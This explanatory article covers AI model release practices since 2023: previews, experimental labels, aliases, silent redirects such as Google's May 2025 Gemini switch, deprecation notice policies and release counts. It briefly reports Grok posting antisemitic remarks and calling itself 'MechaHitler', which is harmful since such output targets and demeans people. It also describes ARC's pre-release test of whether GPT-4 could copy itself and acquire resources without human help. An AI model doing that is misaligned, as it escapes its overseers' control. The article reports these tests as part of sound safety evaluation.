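# Preview, experimental and rolling releases of AI models since 2023

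## What a model version is and how releases worked before 2023

AI developers release models under labels from the software industry. A *preview* is a release that the developer calls unfinished. *Experimental* is Google's label for an early release that it may replace without notice. *General availability*, or GA, is the stage at which a developer declares a model a finished, supported product. A *rolling update* puts a new version behind a name that people already use, so they move to it without choosing to. Until 2023, developers usually released a leading model as a numbered version, after months of testing and with one set of documents. Previews, experimental releases and rolling updates have since become common. They complicate work that depends on identifying a specific model, such as testing its safety before release or applying laws that attach duties to it.

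The system a person types a question into always includes more than a model, so it isn't obvious what counts as a version.

### What produces an answer

The central part of a model version is its *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A general-purpose model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight sets the strength of a connection between units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes on its examples, so nobody writes them by hand. Developers save the weights at various points during training. Each saved set is called a *checkpoint*, and a released model is a checkpoint the developer chose.

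Training has two broad phases. In the first, a very large run, the model learns to predict the next word of a text. *Post-training* then shapes its behaviour and skills, for example by having people rank sample answers and shifting the weights towards the kind they prefer. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, it wrote that without post-training the model needed careful prompting even to respond to a question with an answer. It added that GPT-4's capabilities seemed to come mainly from the first run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds, however, that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A developer can therefore change a model's abilities, as well as its behaviour, without repeating the expensive first run.

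A model's behavior depends on more than its weights. It also depends on the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's message. Changing this prompt can have drastic effects even though the weights stay the same. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and referred to itself as "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had slipped into the system prompt, not the underlying model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company traced the problem to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, then removed the code and published the new prompt. The diagnosis is xAI's own, but it is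 technically plausible.

Safety filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for instance, lists classifiers that screen the prompts people send to that image generator. Developers also make other changes outside the model. In 2022 OpenAI introduced a technique "at the system level" for DALL·E 2, the generator's predecessor, without changing the product's name. The technique applied when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

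Some products add a *router*, software that picks a model for each request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user asks for. Smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the same question could go to a different model a month later even if neither model had changed. Fortune (2025) reported after the launch that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. In November 2025, OpenAI said the "Auto" setting would continue to route each query, according to the programmer Simon Willison's note on GPT-5.1 (Willison (2025)).

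### Which changes get a new name

A change to any of these parts can alter what users get, but the developer decides which changes get a new version number, so the number doesn't measure how much has changed. A new large training run nearly always gets one. Another round of post-training may get a decimal, a date or no visible label, and changes to system prompts, filters and routers mostly get no public number.

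This problem is sharper for programmers who build on a model. Their software sends requests to an *endpoint*, meaning an address together with a model name. The name can refer to a *snapshot*, a version, usually dated, that the developer offers as fixed, or it can be an *alias*, which points to whichever version the developer currently chooses. GPT-4 launched with both. OpenAI said it would automatically update "gpt-4" to its recommended stable model as new versions appeared, while "gpt-4-0314" would stay on the launch version, with support promised only until June 14, three months later. OpenAI also said that versions would now come out regularly, and it published a testing tool, Evals, partly so that users could track performance from one to the next. GPT-4 looks in hindsight like the last big release of the old kind, but OpenAI already had the means to make rolling updates when it launched.

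### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, in February 2019, but at first withheld most of it because the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the model's four sizes one at a time. The version with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights) came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and finally the full 1.5 billion. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the last release to November 5.

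During the nine months, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse and found some discussion of it but little actual misuse. Four outside institutions studied the model, among them Cornell University, which examined how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute, which explored how terrorists might use the model. OpenAI used what it learned from the smaller versions in its decisions about the larger ones. In August it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan for the largest, but neither did. By November other groups had released bigger models, which somewhat weakened the case for caution, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give later developers a test case of a complete staged release.

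A staged release is a little like a preview, since the public gets something before the developer has finished deciding what to release. But each stage of GPT-2 was a separate, permanent model. OpenAI published the weights, so a researcher who downloaded the May version could run exactly that version in November, or today. The pace also suited research into the model's social effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged releases have no standard time frame, but that substantial research of this kind takes several weeks, months and sometimes years.

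On June 11, 2020, OpenAI (2020) opened an interface through which approved customers could send text to GPT-3 and receive text back, but it kept the model's weights private. It did so partly for commercial reasons and partly because most firms could not afford to run so large a model. OpenAI also argued that it could narrow or withdraw access if a use proved harmful, which is impossible once people have copies of the weights. It called the launch a "private beta rather than general availability" and told customers that it was constantly upgrading its technology. OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for access on November 18, 2021, citing progress on safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better.

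A company that hosts a model can block a spammer or fix a fault for everyone at once, and the same control lets it replace the model. Customers who have no copy of the old model can then compare the new one only with the old model's saved answers.

### Model cards and system cards

The documents that accompany releases originated separately, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). The paper proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses and its test results, broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. One motivating case was commercial face recognition, whose errors on darker-skinned women had come to light only after the systems were in use. The paper also suggested recording the model's version and how it differed from earlier ones, so that readers could tell which version had a known bug.

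A model card describes a model, but a product usually includes more than a model. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) made this point when the company published a prototype card for Instagram's ranking of posts. The underlying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), proposed an overview of a system's components and how they interact. Meta acknowledged that no card could be definitive because its systems change constantly, and it suggested adding a time stamp to show when the card was last updated.

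OpenAI took up both ideas for generative models. One of its early system cards, from April 2022, covered DALL·E 2 while it was a preview for a limited number of people. Documentation for unfinished releases therefore predates 2023, and a preview label doesn't by itself explain a missing card.

### GPT-4 as the baseline

Later practice is easiest to judge against the release of GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI launched it on March 14, 2023 (Willison, 2023). OpenAI says it spent six of the roughly seven months in between on safety research, risk assessment and revising the model.

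Most of the work in that time was *pre-deployment evaluation*, which means testing for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before anyone outside the company, except the testers, gets access. From August, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education to attack the model and look for failures. Its staff built automated tests for hate speech and for advice on self-harm and crime, and ran them on successive checkpoints. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an independent research group, tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this.

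The card covers twelve areas of risk, including invented facts, disinformation, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, economic effects and users' overreliance on the model. It compares two versions, "GPT-4-early", which had minimal safety training, and "GPT-4-launch". It also describes safeguards outside the model's weights, including usage policies, monitoring and content classifiers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. The card does not cover image input or further training of the model by customers.

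Readers of such a card assume that the model tested is the model people use, and the 82% applies to the released model only if that is true. Even here it was only loosely true. The outside experts worked with early versions and with precursors of the launch version. ARC never had the final model, which OpenAI said could keep more text in context and was better at solving problems. Both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions in ARC's tests. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the deployed version, and do its own further training on it, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. According to the card, the company's internal attack-testing of GPT-4-launch dates to March 10, four days before release, though staff had tested several similar versions beforehand.

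The baseline is therefore seven months of testing spent mostly on close relatives of the final model, with a much shorter look at the final product, and a public document that states which testers had which version. This disclosure matters because it lets outsiders see the gap between the tested and released versions and argue about its size. Even testing the final version throughout would not have settled everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

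### What software betas have in common with this, and what they don't

Software companies have given unfinished programs to outside users for decades. Traditionally, volunteers tested a *beta* and reported faults, and the company fixed what it could before shipping a final version on disks. Once programs moved to the web and ran on the company's own servers, engineers could change them for every user overnight. Google's email service, Gmail, kept its beta label from 2004 to 2009 while millions of people relied on it. Companies that worked this way learned to send a change to a small share of users first and to reverse it quickly if something broke. AI developers adopted both the terms and the practices, and the practices worked well for the software around a model.

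They fit the weights less well. When a programmer changes ordinary code, a colleague can compare the old and new text to see what changed. Programmers still test large programs because they can behave unexpectedly, but reading the changes narrows the search. Between two checkpoints of a model, billions of numbers may have changed slightly. Researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly, so a list of the differences would not tell them what the new model will do, and they have to run it to find out.

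A change in weights can also affect behavior the developer did not mean to change. Before post-training, GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right. Post-training weakened that match, though no engineer intended it and no line of code recorded it. OpenAI found the change by measuring confidence before and after. The Grok failure falls between an ordinary software bug and a change in weights. The faulty instruction was plain text, which xAI could find and delete, but reading it in advance would not have shown what the model would do with it. After a small repair to ordinary software, an engineer can often retest only the affected parts, but after new post-training there is no reliable way to identify those parts, so an old test result applies to the new version only as far as someone has checked.

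## How a model's name is tied to the model that answers

An old test result is useful only to someone who knows which version of a model they are using, and most people can judge that only from the model's name. How precisely the name identifies the version depends on how they access the model.

### From a request to an answer

Suppose a programmer has built software on gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. The software sends requests to OpenAI's *API*, the interface through which programs use its models. Each request contains the user's text and the model's name. OpenAI's servers match the name to a running model, pass it the text and return the answer with some data about the request. The name refers to a dated snapshot, so the same weights should answer every request until OpenAI retires it. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoting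 the company's notice gave the retirement date as December 10, 2026. After that, the programmer has to use a different model.

When software requests a model by an alias, the provider can switch the model that answers without any change to the software. On January 21, 2026, Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at gemini-3-flash-preview, and on May 19 it pointed the alias at gemini-3.5-flash.

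In a chat app, the user sees only a product name. ChatGPT's menu may offer "GPT-5.1 Thinking", but OpenAI chooses the checkpoint, the system prompt and any routing behind that name. One product name can cover two models, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did. Chat users also can't choose to stay on a fixed snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, ChatGPT users lost all three versions of GPT-5.1 on March 11, 2026, while programmers could still reach them through the API. Programmers can also request whatever model ChatGPT currently uses under the name "chat-latest". When OpenAI updated "chat-latest" on October 7, 2026, it recommended its GPT-6 models instead for software in regular use.

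The data returned with an answer can identify the model that produced it. Google's API includes a modelVersion field for this purpose. The field is only Google's own account of which model it ran, but in May 2025 it showed developers that they were not getting the model they had requested.

### Google's four labels

Google sorts its models into stable, preview, latest and experimental. The definitions below come from Google's documentation of mid-2026.

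| Label | What the name refers to | What Google promises |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | One specific model, such as gemini-3.5-flash | The model "usually" doesn't change; Google recommends it for most software with real customers |
| Preview | An unfinished model, usually a paid one, sometimes with tighter limits on use | At least two weeks' notice before retirement |
| Latest | The newest release of one type of model, whether stable, preview or experimental | Two weeks' notice by email before a switch (narrowed in July 2026) |
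| Experimental | An early model for gathering feedback, typically unsuitable for software with real customers | Nothing about how long it will stay available |

On July 20, 2026, Google limited its email notice for "latest" names to breaking changes, according to *Gemini Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of edits to Google's documentation. A breaking change usually means one that stops existing code from working, so a new model that accepts the same requests but answers them differently may arrive without an email.

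In late summer 2025, Google's *Gemini models* documentation set no notice period for preview models. It described them as "not stable" and their availability as subject to change. Google also reserved the right to swap one experimental model for another "without prior notice", and did not guarantee that an experimental model would ever become a stable one.

Google's "preview" and "experimental" labels were also hard to tell apart. On the same page, Google listed retired previews, including the one at the centre of the May 2025 dispute, in a table headed "Previous experimental models". Earlier that year, it had told users that experimental models would appear as "Preview" in the menu of AI Studio, its website for trying out models. A customer paying for a preview could reasonably have wondered whether the no-notice rule applied to it.

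Names without a date have also changed meaning. In Google's 2025 documentation, gemini-2.0-flash was an alias for the newest stable version of that model, and gemini-2.0-flash-001 was a fixed version. Under the convention Google has used since September 2025, a name in the same format as gemini-2.0-flash, such as gemini-3.5-flash, refers to one specific model.

Businesses can also get the models through Google Cloud, which has its own retirement rules. Google announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out and closes the old model to new users a month before that date. Requests made after retirement typically return an error.

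### The redirect of May 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 under an experimental name, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, which was free to use. On April 4 it added gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 for paying customers. On May 6 it released a new version, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, which was better at coding and calling outside tools. Google wrote in its changelog that the March preview's name would now "automatically point to the new version". In its blog announcement, as a developer quoted it in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), it added that "no action is required to use the improved model".

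Google announced the redirect, but only on the day it happened. Many developers still called it silent, because a request for the March model produced no error or warning and returned an answer in the usual format from a different model. One paying customer posted the response data in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, the main complaint thread on Google's developer forum. The request was for the 03-25 preview and contained about 102,000 tokens (pieces of words). The modelVersion field in the response was 05-06, and the answer was cut short and unusable. The customer had spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code, since a wrong model name normally produces an obvious failure.

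In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one team reported that its internal tests were now "consistently failing in lots of cases" and that the model responded more slowly, invented more facts and tended to skip the reasoning step. Another developer had to rewrite system prompts to recover some of the old behaviour. Several developers missed the March model's willingness to tell them they were wrong. In a separate thread, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a forum member blamed the redirect for the failure of a support app but conceded that the preview policy technically allowed Google to withdraw the model.

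Most of this is anecdote from people angry enough to post, and few of them gave figures. The best evidence in the thread is a public benchmark that tested both versions on the same task, recalling long works of fiction. According to one poster, the March model had scored 90% on texts of 120,000 tokens. After the switch, results for the two preview names were nearly identical, while the experimental name, which still led to the March model, kept its much higher score.

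Some users liked the new version. The developer who quoted Google's announcement called it "nothing short of stunning" for building small apps, and a critic in the complaint thread conceded that it followed instructions better. Google was probably right that the May version was better at code. But the redirect also moved people who had chosen the March version for other reasons, such as reading long documents, before they could test the replacement.

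On May 7, response data for the experimental name still listed gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 as the model. Free users had therefore kept the original model while paying customers had lost it, so the name with the weakest guarantees was temporarily the more stable one. Access through the experimental name was cut off when, according to one poster, Logan Kilpatrick of Google announced a temporary pause in free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro because of high demand. The poster suspected that developers had rushed to the experimental name once they learned which model it served. That is possible, but the timing is the only evidence offered.

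The March model remained available on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. Developers there sent the same requests to both preview names and got clearly different outputs, which indicated that neither name redirected to the other. For some weeks, then, the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 referred to different models on two Google services.

### What Google promised, and what it did

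Google took eight days to reply formally, according to the updated title of the complaint thread. A product manager for the Gemini API gave a fuller answer in *Massive Regression*, a thread about a different complaint, the removal of the model's detailed reasoning from AI Studio. The manager said Google had been releasing previews quickly to get feedback and work towards a good final version, and had learned that developers needed "sufficient heads up" before changes. The manager said Google would now give early notice of any switch and publish clear guidelines on endpoint stability along with the coming GA releases.

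Google soon had to act on the first commitment, and mostly kept it. On June 5 the company announced that the 05-06 preview would redirect to the finished model, gemini-2.5-pro, on June 26, and it did. Users got three weeks' notice, where previously they had none, but the communication was still poor. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a customer still requesting the March preview had received an email saying that 05-06 would end on June 19, and could not tell what would happen to 03-25. Another forum member had to explain that 03-25 had been gone for weeks. Even after the June switch, a paying user asked in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* whether Google had silently redirected that model as well. The reply confirmed the redirect and referred the user to the changelog.

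Gemini 2.5 Pro reached general availability on June 17, but the documentation from later that summer still had no notice period for previews and did not cover whether the model behind a dated name could change. A later version added the two-week notice period.

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro Preview on November 18, 2025 as its leading reasoning model, and in January pointed the alias gemini-pro-latest at it. On February 19, 2026, Google released the successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A week later it announced that the older preview would shut down on March 9, and on that day it redirected the older model's name to the successor. The older model had been available for 111 days and never reached general availability. Customers had 11 days' notice, three fewer than the minimum in the mid-2026 documentation. A company that tested the model in December and started building on it in January would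 have had about a month of use before the announcement.

The table below compares this case with others in Google's changelog. The last two entries come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notices.

| Name | Label | Time from release to switch or shutdown | Notice in the changelog | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | Preview | 32 days | None | Redirect to the 05-06 preview |
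| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | Preview | 51 days | 21 days | Redirect to gemini-2.5-pro |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | Preview | 111 days | 11 days | Redirect to gemini-3.1-pro-preview |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview | Preview | 83 days | 18 days | Shutdown |
| gemini-3.7-flash | Stable | 56 days | None | Redirect to gemini-3.8-flash |
| gemini-2.5-pro | Stable | About 17 months | 29 days | Redirect to gemini-3.8-flash |
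| gemini-4-argon | Stable | 63 days | 14 days | Redirect to gemini-4-carbon, due December 15, 2026 |

Google now usually gives at least two weeks' notice before retiring a preview. Exceptions include Gemini 3 Pro and an image-generation preview whose shutdown Google announced on November 11, 2025, three days in advance.

More surprisingly, requests for a stable model can also be redirected to a different one. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on August 13, 2026, at an introductory price that was supposed to run until the end of December. On October 8, Google deprecated the model, or marked it for retirement, and was already sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model had lasted half as long as Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Google may have emailed customers beforehand, but its changelog has no earlier warning.

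The redirect of gemini-2.5-pro on December 1 moved customers from the Pro line to the lighter Flash line, at Flash prices. Google warned of breaking changes, such as settings that the new model no longer accepts, so a customer's software could fail even if the customer changed nothing. The replacement for Gemini 4 Argon accepts the same requests at the same rates, but Google says it can spend more tokens thinking about complex tasks, which raises the bill and the waiting time.

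Developers also get conflicting answers about what happens to a retired name. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a 2026 post on Google's forum, Vu_Thanh_Tung, a developer considering a preview for a client's system, asked whether requests would fail or redirect after retirement. The answer was that they fail with a "not found" error unless the software uses the "latest" alias. Google's changelog contradicts this for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and several stable models. Google has largely kept its promise of early notice for previews, but it has not provided clear rules on endpoint stability, since developers still cannot tell from a name's label whether requests to it will eventually fail or go to a different model.

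### How OpenAI and Anthropic differ

OpenAI classes each model in its API as active, deprecated or shut down. An active model has no announced retirement. A deprecated model still works but has a shutdown date, after which the standard API no longer accepts requests for it. OpenAI commits to at least six months' notice for generally available models, according to *OpenAI models*, an independent tracker. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, another outside source, gives at least three months for specialised variants, such as those built for coding or for ChatGPT, and as little as two weeks for previews. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. OpenAI's *Deprecations* includes a notice of June 2, 2026 that gives December 1 as the end date for a group of image models, which roughly fits the policy.

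OpenAI's minimum notice period for previews is about the same as Google's, but the two companies differ on finished models. Google's definition of its stable label doesn't include a notice period, and the company gave Gemini 4 Argon's customers two weeks' notice.

OpenAI's terms are not always clear either. It calls chat-latest a "snapshot", although the model behind it changes. When it announced a long list of retirements in 2026, a developer pointed out in *Deprecation notice* that the list included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the dated snapshot behind it, so readers could not tell whether the model was being retired. In the case of gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, OpenAI had named the snapshot, and the developer using it wanted to know whether the alias gpt-5-mini would survive. If the alias stays and moves to a newer model, switching to it would avoid an outage but bring in a model the developer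 hasn't tested.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to put a date in every full model name, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version. The company dropped the dates with the 4.6 generation, and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot even though it looks like the older alias. Anthropic calls the belief that these new names move to newer versions "a common misconception".

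Once Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The company gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, much more than Google's minimum for previews. An earlier edition of *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, and Anthropic also guaranteed at launch that each model would stay available until a stated date at least a year away. Dates may differ for customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud, and *Model deprecations* advises them to check which ones apply instead of waiting for an email.

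### The case for redirects

AI companies have good reason not to keep every version running, because each model they offer needs computers with its weights loaded, even if few customers still use it. Anthropic estimates that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models, and says it currently has to retire old models to offer new ones. It has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, so it could run them again later, but this doesn't help customers whose software depends on a retired model now.

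Google made the same argument in September 2026, when it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users so as to keep enough capacity for both old and new applications. It recommended newer models "of equivalent quality" to everyone else. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, one user replied that the models were not equivalent, and another complained that the replacements cost more. Outsiders cannot check how short of computing capacity Google is, but a shortage is plausible given how many versions it releases and how much of its service it gives away.

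The preview label is also part of the defence, because someone who builds a business on a product marked unfinished has accepted some risk. Google had told customers that previews were unstable before it redirected one. In *Gemini API Instability During New Model Releases*, a developer, Mahmoud_Zaher, complained about slowdowns in an application that used the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reply began by pointing out that the model was at the preview stage.

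This argument is strongest when a stable alternative exists, but sometimes there was none. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a team had followed Google's advice to use stable models, but its two models were due to retire on June 17, 2026, and the next generation was available only in preview. Google eventually released a stable successor in May and kept the old models running until December. The argument from labels also doesn't apply to the customers of Gemini 3.7 Flash, who had picked a model marked stable.

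A shortage of computers is a reason to retire a model, but not to redirect its requests to a different one. The company could return an error instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But an error stops the customer's software at once, possibly in the middle of the night, whereas a redirect keeps it running, and many applications will work as well or better with the newer model. Redirecting is probably the right choice for a general chatbot. It is a bad choice for the developer in *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, who used a preview's output as a strict criterion for automated decisions and regarded even minor changes in its answers as a serious risk to the whole system. After an error, that developer would at least know to stop and test, while after a redirect the system would keep making decisions with a model nobody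 had checked for the job.

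## How release patterns changed from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released three main versions of GPT-4 in 2023. The launch version came out in March, and a second dated snapshot, gpt-4-0613, followed in June. On November 6 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, which was cheaper and could take in much longer texts, under the name gpt-4-1106-preview. The company said a production-ready version would follow within weeks, but it took five months. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company updated the preview on January 25, 2024 and made the model generally available on April 9. Until then, anyone who wanted to build on OpenAI's newest model had to use a preview version.

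### Previews and experiments, 2024 to 2025

Google used unfinished releases much more heavily. Between August 1, 2024, when it released gemini-1.5-pro-exp-0801, and February 5, 2025, it released twelve experimental versions of its general-purpose models and four finished ones. These counts combine Google's changelog (2026) with its separate list of experimental models, because the changelog omits at least one, gemini-exp-1206.

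The names from that November were especially uninformative because they gave a date but no generation. Google released gemini-exp-1114 on November 14 and gemini-exp-1121 a week later. Its list of experimental models describes the base of both as "Gemini" and names gemini-exp-1206 as their replacement. Google then replaced that model with gemini-2.0-pro-exp-02-05 but never released a stable Gemini 2.0 Pro. The next Pro model it declared finished was Gemini 2.5 Pro, in June 2025. That model had also started under an experimental name, in March, some weeks before Google published a model card for it.

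OpenAI reserved the preview label for a few models that differed from its existing products. On September 12, 2024, it released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The preview lacked some ordinary features, including the system prompt. The finished o1 reached the API 96 days later with an equivalent called a developer message. This roughly matches what most people would expect of a preview, an incomplete product that the developer later completes.

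OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025 as a research preview of its largest and most capable chat model. On April 14, it released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API. A preview label in this period was therefore a poor guide to whether a finished version would follow.

### Point releases

After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI mostly replaced previews with numbered updates. It released GPT-5.1 on November 13, GPT-5.2 on December 11, GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, GPT-5.5 on April 24 and GPT-5.6 on July 9. (OpenAI used the number 5.3 only for a chat model and a coding model.) Each came 28 to 98 days after its predecessor. Anthropic did the same with Opus, long its largest line of models. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Opus 4 in May 2025 and seven successors by September 22, 2026. Each of the last five came 42 to 73 days after the one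 before.

An AI model update can break customers' existing code even when only the decimal in the version number changes. Many software companies give any such update a new first digit, but AI developers don't. Anthropic warned that Opus 4.7 had breaking changes compared with Opus 4.6, and Sonnet 5.5 could break code written for Sonnet 5 in five ways.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI further loosened the link between version numbers and launches. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a naming system in which the number identifies a generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are capability tiers that can each advance on their own schedule. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol one week after GPT-6 Sol. By November 17, 2026, the newest models in the four tiers were GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna.

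OpenAI also changed the models behind existing names. Its changelog lists seven times in 2026 when it switched chat-latest, or one of that alias's predecessors, to a newer ChatGPT model. The changelog has no such entries for 2024 or 2025, although OpenAI introduced an alias of this kind, chatgpt-4o-latest, in August 2024. The difference could be due to better record-keeping as much as to more frequent updates.

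### Counting the releases

The number of releases depends heavily on what counts as one. The table below counts each general-purpose text model named in a company's developer release notes. A preview and its finished version count as two models, as do two sizes released on the same day. The table excludes aliases, models with downloadable weights, and specialised models, such as those for images, speech, video, robotics, search or coding. "Preview" covers any model whose name or entry includes "preview" or "experimental".

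| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 models on 8 days; 2 previews | 15 models on 10 days; 1 preview | 16 models on 9 days; no previews |
| Google | 16 models on 11 days; 11 previews | 19 models on 14 days; 14 previews | 12 models on 11 days; 2 previews |
| Anthropic | 6 models on 5 days; no previews | 7 models on 6 days; no previews | 16 models on 13 days; 1 preview |

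The 2026 figures run to November 24 for OpenAI and November 9 for Anthropic. Google's 2026 figures combine its changelog up to October 13 with the copy in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which covers October 27 to December 3. Anthropic's figures for early 2024 are based on the dates in the names of models it has since retired. The table leaves out 2023 because OpenAI's changelog starts that October and omits even the launch of GPT-4 Turbo.

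Together the three companies released 31 models in 2024, 41 in 2025 and 44 in roughly the first eleven months of 2026. The increase is smaller than talk of constant releases might suggest, and part of it comes from selling more sizes and tiers at once. OpenAI released models on about as many days in 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic sped up most clearly, from six release days in 2025 to thirteen in 2026, or one every 23 days on average between February and November. Three of its sixteen models are restricted versions of models it also sold openly, but leaving them out doesn't change the number of release days.

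The preview label, by contrast, became less common. Among ordinary text models, it applied to 13 of the 31 in 2024 and 15 of the 41 in 2025, but only 3 of the 44 in 2026. Google accounts for nearly all of the decline, though it still uses the label widely on other kinds of models, such as its robotics models and the first version of its Omni video generator. By 2026, developers called most new text models finished.

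### Four Flash models in 106 days

Google's Flash models, its line of fast, relatively cheap models, show that the label has little to do with pace. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) contrasted the line's record pace with the repeated delays to Google's larger Pro model. The changelog confirms the 106-day span. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on May 19, 3.6 on July 21, 3.7 on August 13 and 3.8 on September 2. The last two gaps were 23 and 20 days.

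All four launched as generally available, without a preview. Some still included the kind of changes that feedback on a preview might prompt. For example, Google said that Gemini 3.6 Flash addressed developers' complaints that its predecessor's answers were too wordy.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on February 19, 2026, and the company's changelog shows neither a finished version nor a newer Pro model after that. A customer who chose the preview in February could therefore still be using the newest Pro model in September, while the finished Flash model available in May had three successors by then.

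Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but in early September Google's website still listed it as "coming soon". Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded internal candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash. According to the same report, Flash models progress faster because they need less computing capacity to modify than Pro models, so several research teams can try different approaches in parallel. Google also had a commercial reason to favour Flash, since demand for its API was growing and its supply of computing was tight. Gemini 3.5 Pro doesn't appear in Google's changelog, and the company's next large model was Gemini 4 Argon.

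A quick succession of finished models can raise customers' costs even when list prices stay the same. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose results Shao reports, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash at the high reasoning setting. Google charged the same per token, but the new model produced about 30% more tokens and took more steps when working as an agent. When Google redirected requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash in October, some customers probably paid more for the same work.

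### Previews for chosen partners

In 2026 "preview" also came to mean a restricted release. Any programmer could usually use a preview in 2024, but several of the most prominent previews of 2026 were closed to most people because the developer or the US government considered the model too risky to release widely.

Anthropic publicly announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, but very few people outside the company could examine it. Anthropic gave access by invitation through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme in which organisations used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

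On June 9, 63 days later, Anthropic launched two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes them as identical except for their restrictions. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing participants and put Fable 5 on general sale. Fable 5 would not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and it gave weaker answers about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic said its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics in Fable's place. For programmers, separate classifiers could reject a request outright, and the customer could choose to have another model try it.

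Anthropic suspended both models on June 12, soon after their general release, and restored them on July 1 (*Release notes*, 2026). The US Commerce Department had used export controls to force their withdrawal.

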